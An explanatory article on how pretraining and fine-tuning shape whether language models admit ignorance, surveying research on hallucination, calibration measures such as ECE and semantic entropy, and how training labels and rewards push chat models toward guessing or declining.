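# How fine-tuning teaches a chat model to say that it does not know

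## What changes when a text predictor becomes an assistant?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on dialogues to produce a chat model, which answers users' questions. When a question goes beyond what the network has learned, a base model usually continues with something plausible, which researchers call a hallucination if it is false or invented. A chat model will often decline to answer, in words such as "I don't know". Declining because the model lacks the information is called knowledge refusal.

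*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with two outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball and explained that pickleball combines elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. When the researchers rephrased this as a user's question and asked for a one-word answer, the model apologised, replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name, and gave no sport. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, shows the same contrast for a question about the future. The base version names Sergei Ivanov as the president of Russia in 2080, while the chat version replies that it does not know.

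The Llama study compares a base model with the chat model made from it, which has different weights (the network's learned numerical settings). Lindsey and colleagues instead ran the same network twice. They describe the model in the pickleball run as "operating as a base model", but they mean only that they left out the dialogue format. So Claude 3.5 Haiku could still guess after fine-tuning, but it had learned to respond differently in text where an assistant answers a user.

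### Why the guess is good prediction

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in the training documents. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is −log P(actual next token), averaged over all the training text.

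By this standard pickleball is a good answer. In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins this way goes on to name a sport, and a network with no information about Batkin does best by spreading its probability over the sports that people play. The answer is then drawn more or less at random from that spread, so the network need not have selected pickleball beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, plays the game, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

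The loss gives the network no reason to put most of its probability on "I don't know". Suppose that a thousand training documents contain a sentence like the one about Batkin, and that 998 of them name a sport while in the other two the writer admits to not knowing. The loss is lowest when the network gives the admission an average probability of 0.002, whether it has memorised every person's sport or none. A network that has not memorised the sports spreads the remaining 0.998 more widely across them. If it instead shifted probability to the admission whenever it lacked information, it would make fewer false statements but predict the documents less accurately.

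*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but fails at density estimation, the statistical task of matching the distribution from which the training text came. The paper uses birthdays as an example, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and no pattern connects the name to the date. It shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The proof assumes error-free training text and counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so neither bad data nor the absence of those words can fully explain hallucination.

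### When a base model does produce the words

A base model predicts "I don't know" where a writer or a character would be likely to say it, whether or not the network has the answer. If a schoolboy in a novel cannot name the capital of France, a good predictor will give him the words "I don't know" even though "Paris" is readily available to it. A sports writer, on the other hand, knows which sport a player plays, so the network predicts a sport on a sports page even when it has no information about the player.

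If the text before the question describes a system that does not hallucinate, the Llama 3 base model will often produce "I don't know" for the president of Russia in 2080 and still give a name for 2018. The model need not be detecting that it lacks a fact, because any sensible writer would decline to name a president so far ahead, and the network only has to predict that. The question of whether Batkin plays a sport is harder, because somebody presumably knows the answer. The network declines for the right reason only if its output depends on its own lack of that fact.

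Khalil and Mourad (2026) give a more systematic example in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*. They had the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, fill in a table of facts by completing text rather than answering questions. Nearly a fifth of the table's entries have no answer. For the city where a person died, they gave the model twelve completed lines followed by an unfinished one, and about a third of the completed lines ended in "none". They drew 128 continuations and accepted a city only if it appeared in at least 40% of them. A separate prompt checked whether the person was alive. Over the whole task, the system left blank 89% of the entries that should have been blank, and 72% of its blanks were correct.

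That is a respectable result for a base model, but little of it comes from the network saying that it does not know. The examples made "none" a likely continuation, and a voting rule outside the network left the answer blank when the guesses disagreed. Also, "none" in the column for place of death means that the person is still alive, not that the answer is unknown.

### The assistant as one character among many

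Even without fine-tuning, a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant. Developers format the text as a transcript with turns for a Human (or User) and an Assistant. They put the user's words in the Human turn and let the network continue the Assistant's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early version in which fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant preceded the real one. The network still predicts text as before, but that text is now a helpful character's next line.

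Much of the literature therefore describes a chat model as producing the words of a character. Shanahan and colleagues, following the pseudonymous writer Janus, call the base model together with its sampling procedure a simulator, and call the characters it produces simulacra. The training text includes the words of experts, fools, novelists and forum users, and the simulator can continue any of them. On this view, the simulator has no beliefs or authentic voice. The assistant persona, the character whose turns a chat model writes, is one of many possible simulacra. Marks and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character. They develop this comparison into the persona selection model, a hypothesis about what fine-tuning does, but are unsure how complete an account it is.

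Comparing the network to an author and the assistant to a character separates two sources of error. Marks and colleagues observe that when a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may share it. An assistant that confidently names the wrong sport resembles the second case, because the character is supposed to be knowledgeable but the network that generates the character's words lacks the fact. Shanahan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup still names France as the champions. A helpful and knowledgeable person would either know the right answer or admit to not knowing it.

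Giving the persona an honest character therefore cannot be enough. The description of the assistant can include "admits it when it does not know", and a network trained on text featuring many honest people can write such a character. But the network must also identify when the assistant should admit this, which depends on what the network itself has stored, and novels and forum threads contain no information about that.

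### Two ways of changing the weights

Developers combine the transcript format with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair example prompts with the responses they want and train the network to predict those responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second network trained on people's preferences between responses, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, then rewards for verifiably correct answers.

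Either method can make "I don't know" a likely reply, since an example can contain the words and a score can favour them. But neither method automatically connects the words to the network's lack of an answer. A model could just as well learn to produce them for questions that look difficult, or for unusual names. To make that connection, Meta's developers trained the chat version of Llama 3 to refuse questions that it was unsure about. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sets out the principle they followed, that fine-tuning should align the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

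The effect of fine-tuning also varies with the kind of question. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Tülu 3, a series of models built from it that has published checkpoints from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the models held back from answering more often on most kinds of question that call for it. They held back less often on questions that leave out a needed detail, with a sharp drop at the supervised stage. The researchers suspect that the training examples included few such questions.

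### What counts as a knowledge refusal

Chat models also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. In a safety refusal, the request is harmful or against policy. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched prompts to show the difference. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. If the target is fictional, the model should decline because there is nothing to know. If the target is real and sensitive, the number may well be obtainable, but the model should not give it out. The replies can look much alike, but "I don't know" is true in the first case and may be false in the second. Marks and colleagues make the same point about a model told to keep its developer's hidden instructions confidential. It can truthfully reply that it can't say, but "I don't know" would be a lie.

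A hedged answer still contains an answer, and researchers do not always agree on whether it counts as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly, including caveats, expressions of uncertainty and partial answers. An abstention rate measured this way will tend to be higher than one that counts only plain refusals.

Then there are questions that nobody could answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* covers six situations in which a model should hold back:

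- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- events may have overtaken the training data
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint
- the context lacks a needed detail
- the user's intention is unclear

A question that gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight, lacks a detail. The question of who will be president of Russia in 2080 has an unknown answer. Except for events after training, these defects lie in the question or in the state of human knowledge, so they are the same for every model, and a model might learn to spot many of them from the wording alone. Whether a model should decline the Batkin question, however, depends on the particular model. Success on one sort of question is also a poor guide to success on another. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested ranged from near-perfect on one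 set of unanswerable questions to almost never abstaining on a medical set.

### The four outcomes

Responses to answerable questions fall into four categories, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether it gives one. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls these categories knowledge quadrants.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
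|---|---|---|
| **It knows the answer** | correct answer | over-refusal |
| **It does not know the answer** | hallucination | knowledge refusal |

A chat model may rarely say that it does not know. When Cheng and colleagues searched the replies of Llama-2-7b-chat, an early chat model from Meta, for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure", they found very few. Instructions to hold back do not always help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a much larger chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

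The rows of the table are harder to define than the columns, because they depend on how we measure whether the model knows the answer. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten responses to each trivia question and, in their main setting, counted the answer as known only if all ten were correct. A question the model gets right nine times in ten is therefore classed as unknown, and declining to answer it counts as a success. Under a lower threshold, the same reply would be an over-refusal. When the model does answer, they classify the reply by whether it is correct, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. For example, if there is a Michael Batkin who plays pickleball, Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion would count as a correct answer.

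## Does the base model know how sure it is, and does that signal survive fine-tuning?

A chat model can decline for the right reason only if something in the network differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Researchers have looked for that difference in three places, and they use "confidence" or "certainty" for all three.

The simplest measure is token probability, the probability that the network gives to the next token. Researchers can average or multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer to score the whole answer. A second measure is agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Measuring agreement requires no answer key, unlike the ten-sample test that Cheng and colleagues used to decide what a model knew. The third measure is an internal state, a pattern in the network's activity that separates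 familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones before the model answers. Researchers detect such patterns with a probe, a small statistical model fitted to the network's activity, or by finding individual features, such as those that respond to familiar names.

These measures can give conflicting results. A network that has learned a common misconception may give the wrong answer a high probability and repeat it in every sample. It may also recognize a person's name without having stored the fact needed to answer the question.

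### Many wordings for one answer

A network can have the answer and still give a token a low probability, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of France, and it replies "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital of France is Paris" three times. No wording has a share above 40%, but all ten answers mean the same thing. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of each alternative. With natural logarithms, it is 1.09 over the exact wordings and 0 over the meanings. If ten answers to the question about Michael Batkin named pickleball four times, golf three times and tennis three times, the entropy would be 1.09 over both the wordings and the meanings, because the three sports are different answers.

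In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this distinction. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped answers that implied each other, and computed the entropy over the groups. They scored the method by AUROC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 0.5. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, so agreement among answers is still informative after fine-tuning.

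Semantic entropy depends on how the method groups answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. It also misses consistent errors, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0.

### Calibration and how to measure it

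To find out whether a confidence score means what it appears to mean, researchers compare it with the share of answers that are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns confidence q, a fraction q are correct:

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

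ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m. The table works this out for 100 invented answers in three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this model is overconfident.

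A low ECE is not enough for a model that has to choose which questions to decline. The model in the table is right 55 times out of 100. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.55, its ECE would be 0, but those confidence scores would not help pick out the 45 wrong answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a real case in which training a model only to reduce its calibration error pushed it towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

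### Can a network predict its own success?

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed the possible answers, each labeled with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option.

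For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true", which they call P(True), was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and poorly calibrated when it did not. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and trained an extra output on the network to predict the fraction that were correct.

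On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks, its AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing short programs and 0.606 for completing stories, and its calibration was often poor. A high P(IK) might also mean only that a question is easy for any model, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the score partly reflects what a particular model has learned.

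Training P(IK) changed the whole network, so the result does not show that the base model already contained such an estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did not change the network. They asked an open-weight base model, Qwen2.5-7B, each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe to the network's activity at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. A single direction in that activity had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, although the prompt did not mention confidence. On questions held out from the fitting, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy.

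### Calibration at the level of meaning

Early evidence of good calibration in base models came mostly from tests where one token was the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to free-form replies in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They showed each model five worked examples, sampled 50 replies to a new question and grouped the replies that meant the same thing. The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 70%. If the model is well calibrated, the largest group will hold the right answer for about 70% of the questions with that confidence.

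The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, since they make more mistakes but their answers also vary more.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this as a by-product of the pretraining loss. Suppose a network puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. If we count only whether the favoured answer is right, the average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so pretraining should make this change if the network can learn it. But the network generates one token at a time, so it must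 adjust the first token's probabilities before the wording of the reply is fixed. To do that, it must be able to compute from the question alone how its answers would be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left to make. They conjecture that pretraining leaves none, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

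The theory implies that calibration can break down when a model reasons step by step, because the network often cannot predict at the outset which answer the reasoning will reach. Base models did become underconfident on math problems when they reasoned first. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled solutions reached a different one. The researchers also trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question, how the model's answers would be distributed. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well.

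### Why a calibrated model still gets facts wrong

A network with no information about a person's birthday is well calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Sampling from that distribution produces a specific date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound on a base model's error rate. They start from the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors, and a classifier accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above a threshold. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, then

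error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

For birthdays absent from the training data, the network has no basis for distinguishing the true date from false ones, so the classifier is wrong about half the time. Because |V|/|E| is also small, the bound is close to 1.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training text gives them. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, initially changes the loss at a rate whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, some rescaling of this kind would lower the loss, so pretraining should leave δ small. A base model that made no errors on such facts would need a large δ, so it would be badly calibrated.

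For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers derive a bound from something easier to count. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training statements whose subject appears exactly once, not counting admissions of ignorance. It is useful because of an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of items that occur once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one that has not occurred at all. For birthdays, the singleton rate therefore estimates the share of new questions from the same source that will be about people whose birthdays the network has never met. With at least 99% probability,

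error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. Take 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about someone who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must then err on at least 18% of birthday questions. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.90 and the bound would be empty. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about sr, so for large N there is little room to improve the bound.

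The bound assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the training statements, but people may ask an assistant about obscure subjects more or less often than documents mention them. It also applies only to models that stay calibrated in this sense, so a fine-tuned model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" to every question about a birthday missing from the training data.

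### Uncertainty that does not reach the text

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model without any fine-tuning would put its uncertainty into words. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of pre-modern China. They measured how familiar a passage was to the model using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens at each step.

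They wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event. In one invented event, an emperor orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. In one mixed prompt, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and then presents the art of flight. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented events, and 132.8 for the mixed prompts.

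The model's replies showed no matching rise in doubt. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar questions and in 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. In the classical texts, officials often begin a confident answer with "this foolish minister does not know", and the model reproduced such formulas in familiar kinds of exchange. The higher rate on familiar questions is uncertain, because the comparison rests on seven checkpoints from one training run. The evidence is clearer that doubt did not increase with training. Between the first and last of those checkpoints, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones grew from 1.21 to 1.50 on a small set of prompts, while the share of replies to unfamiliar questions that expressed doubt stayed between about 2% and 8%.

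The researchers repeated the tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones. Counting their own model, six of the eight had higher perplexity on invented history. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models. None of the eight expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 model completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion".

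Perplexity in this study measures how unexpected the researchers' prompt was, not how sure the model is of an answer. Some of the difference in perplexity between real and invented events may come from familiar phrasing. The words for "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", part of a real prompt, occur 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for conquering the Arab Empire never occurs. Chen and colleagues call entropy a second internal signal, but they describe the continuations of real and invented events as equal in entropy, so their evidence comes from perplexity. They conclude that a model needs explicit training to express ignorance. Their results fit that view, but they did not fine-tune any of these models to test it, and the largest had only 1.56 billion parameters.

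Asking a base model to state its confidence as a number reveals a similar gap. In Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar found that the direction in the model's internal activity that predicts stated confidence is almost at right angles to the direction that predicts accuracy, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The activity contains information about likely success, but the stated number seems to depend on something else. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, a related measurement gave a cosine as low as −0.63, so the two directions were opposed.

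### What fine-tuning does to calibration

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The plots cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects. Before fine-tuning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.074.

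Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the dialogue format in six open-weight models. On MMLU, the average ECE was 0.062 for the base versions, 0.193 for the fine-tuned versions without the dialogue format, and 0.220 with it. Fine-tuning therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error, while raising accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True) and 27 when they chose from a verbal scale running from "very low" to "very high".

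Researchers disagree about which stage of fine-tuning harms calibration. On Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, supervised fine-tuning should do less harm because it uses the same loss as pretraining. They compared Mistral 7B with two models built from it, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO model was clearly worse calibrated. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found substantial miscalibration after supervised fine-tuning alone. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a fully open model, had an ECE of 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning.

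The two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues used average token probability, which depends on both the wording and the content of an answer. If supervised fine-tuning taught the model to phrase its answers in a fixed way, this measure would rise even if the content of the answers varied as much as before.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the loss matters. The researchers took Qwen3-4B, a chat model whose fine-tuning had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning restored calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning improved accuracy but barely changed the AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.809, and DPO gave a similar pattern. The training data covered the tested tasks and included exercises in judging answers, so ordinary supervised examples might not have the same benefit.

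Reinforcement learning objectives do not usually include a term that keeps a model's probabilities in line with its accuracy, and developers may not notice when calibration gets worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training degrades calibration because developers optimise for accuracy and generally do not measure calibration, and scoring that gives "I don't know" no credit adds to the problem.

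### What remains in the chat model

A chat model whose output is poorly calibrated can still contain the underlying information about how sure it is. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of an Anthropic model trained on human preferences just by dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distribution without changing the order of the options, so a split of 95% to 5% becomes about 76% to 24%. The same temperature worked on three tests, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly exaggerated differences that were already there.

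A single temperature fitted on one set of questions does not always work on another. When Tan and colleagues tried this with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was worse by 0.089 on average. They had more success using the base model as a reference. On TriviaQA, the chat model's own token probabilities had an ECE of 0.173, while the base model's probabilities for the same answers had an ECE of 0.031. They then fitted a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's, without using any information about which answers were right. Confidence computed through this map had an ECE of 0.039. The chat model's internal state must therefore still contain most of the information in the base model's probabilities for these answers.

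The correction was less successful on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The map lowered the ECE from 0.453 to 0.249, close to the 0.246 from using the base model directly, so the base model was the limit. This result is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found, because they measured the spread of a base model's own answers, whereas Tan and colleagues had base models score replies written by chat models.

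Miao and Ungar instead intervened on the network's activity, using a direction computed in base models that raises stated confidence. They added or subtracted this direction while the fine-tuned versions were running. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 88% without intervention, 11% with the strongest subtraction and 96% with the strongest addition. The direction for stating confidence therefore survives fine-tuning at least in part. The experiment does not show whether the direction that tracks accuracy also survives, which a model would need to decline the questions it would get wrong.

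## Why does ordinary fine-tuning teach a model to guess?

Even if a chat model retains information about how likely it is to be right, ordinary training examples may teach it to ignore that information. In supervised fine-tuning, the writer of an example knows the answer, but the model may not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, that this mismatch teaches models to hallucinate.

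### The right label depends on the model

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained network as containing a graph of facts. Fine-tuning teaches the network to use that graph to answer questions. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the network has this fact, the example teaches it to report what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If that fact was missing from its pretraining data, training still rewards the network for giving a title. A model can fit both examples by producing a plausible answer whether or not it has the fact. Checking the training data for errors would not help, because "Solo" is correct.

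Conversely, if the writer answers "I don't know" to a question that the model could answer, the example teaches the model to withhold what it knows. The right answer for an example therefore depends on what the particular model knows, and the people who write the examples usually cannot tell what that is.

Using a stronger model to write the answers does not solve this. Schulman gave the example of Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's output, and predicted that such models would hallucinate more. In a post restating the argument, Yoav Goldberg (2023) adds that the smaller model may also copy the larger model's refusals on questions the smaller one could have answered.

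Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) gives an earlier and more general version. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate what an expert did. If h is information that the expert had and the model lacks, the model's best prediction of the expert's response x is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a plausible h at random and then responding as if it were fact. A model that imitates sports experts will therefore guess a sport for Michael Batkin and state it as confidently as an expert would.

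Goldberg suggests that a model trained on an answer it does not know might memorise that one answer, which he regards as harmless but not very useful. Or it might generalise and learn to make things up. He and Schulman both concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, which can give invented answers low scores.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a prediction about which guess a model will make. A network cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question from the question itself. It can still reduce its average loss by learning which responses are common among such questions. The best single distribution of responses for all of them is

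P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target response and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is simply how often each response occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this distribution whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice test MMLU. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right option a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over options A to D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were still evenly spread. Both models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved towards a 25% probability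 for each option, while the other moved towards 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

For trivia questions, Kang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the training data:

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it gave that reply more and more often instead.
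- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, its replies did not vary with familiarity.

The random labels show that a model learns to decline unfamiliar questions only if its training examples link the words for declining to unfamiliar questions.

The fallback also appeared in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When declining also lost 3 points, guessing scored better, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined. Reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, behaved similarly. If all their unfamiliar training examples were correct responses, they gave high scores to unfamiliar responses whether or not these were true.

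These experiments directly test Schulman's argument, and results with Mistral 7B were similar. But the models were fine-tuned for narrow tasks, and Kang and colleagues note that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

### When do new facts do harm?

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S base model on questions such as "Where is Benedict located?". Before training, they asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

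They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with true answers, varying the share that was unknown, and tested it on other questions. Accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. When they made up half of the training set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. The relationship was close to linear:

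accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

When every training example was unknown to the base model, accuracy on the facts it knew best fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes. So the harm appeared as the model memorised new facts, which Goldberg had expected to be harmless.

However, Gekhman and colleagues measured how much the model forgot of what it already knew, whereas Schulman was concerned with questions it could not answer. The model trained on a set in which half the facts were unknown to it answered every test question, both at peak accuracy and after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy therefore could not show whether it had become more inclined to guess, and the experiment does not show how early in training that happens.

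The damage extended to kinds of question that were missing from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later tested that explanation against two others. One is that new facts compete with old ones for limited storage, and the other is that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things.

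In one experiment, researchers taught a small Qwen model up to a million invented facts about which country a place was in. Some of the place names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places that the base model had known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, although the model memorised those facts just as completely. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal activity for the invented names became more similar to its activity for real cities.

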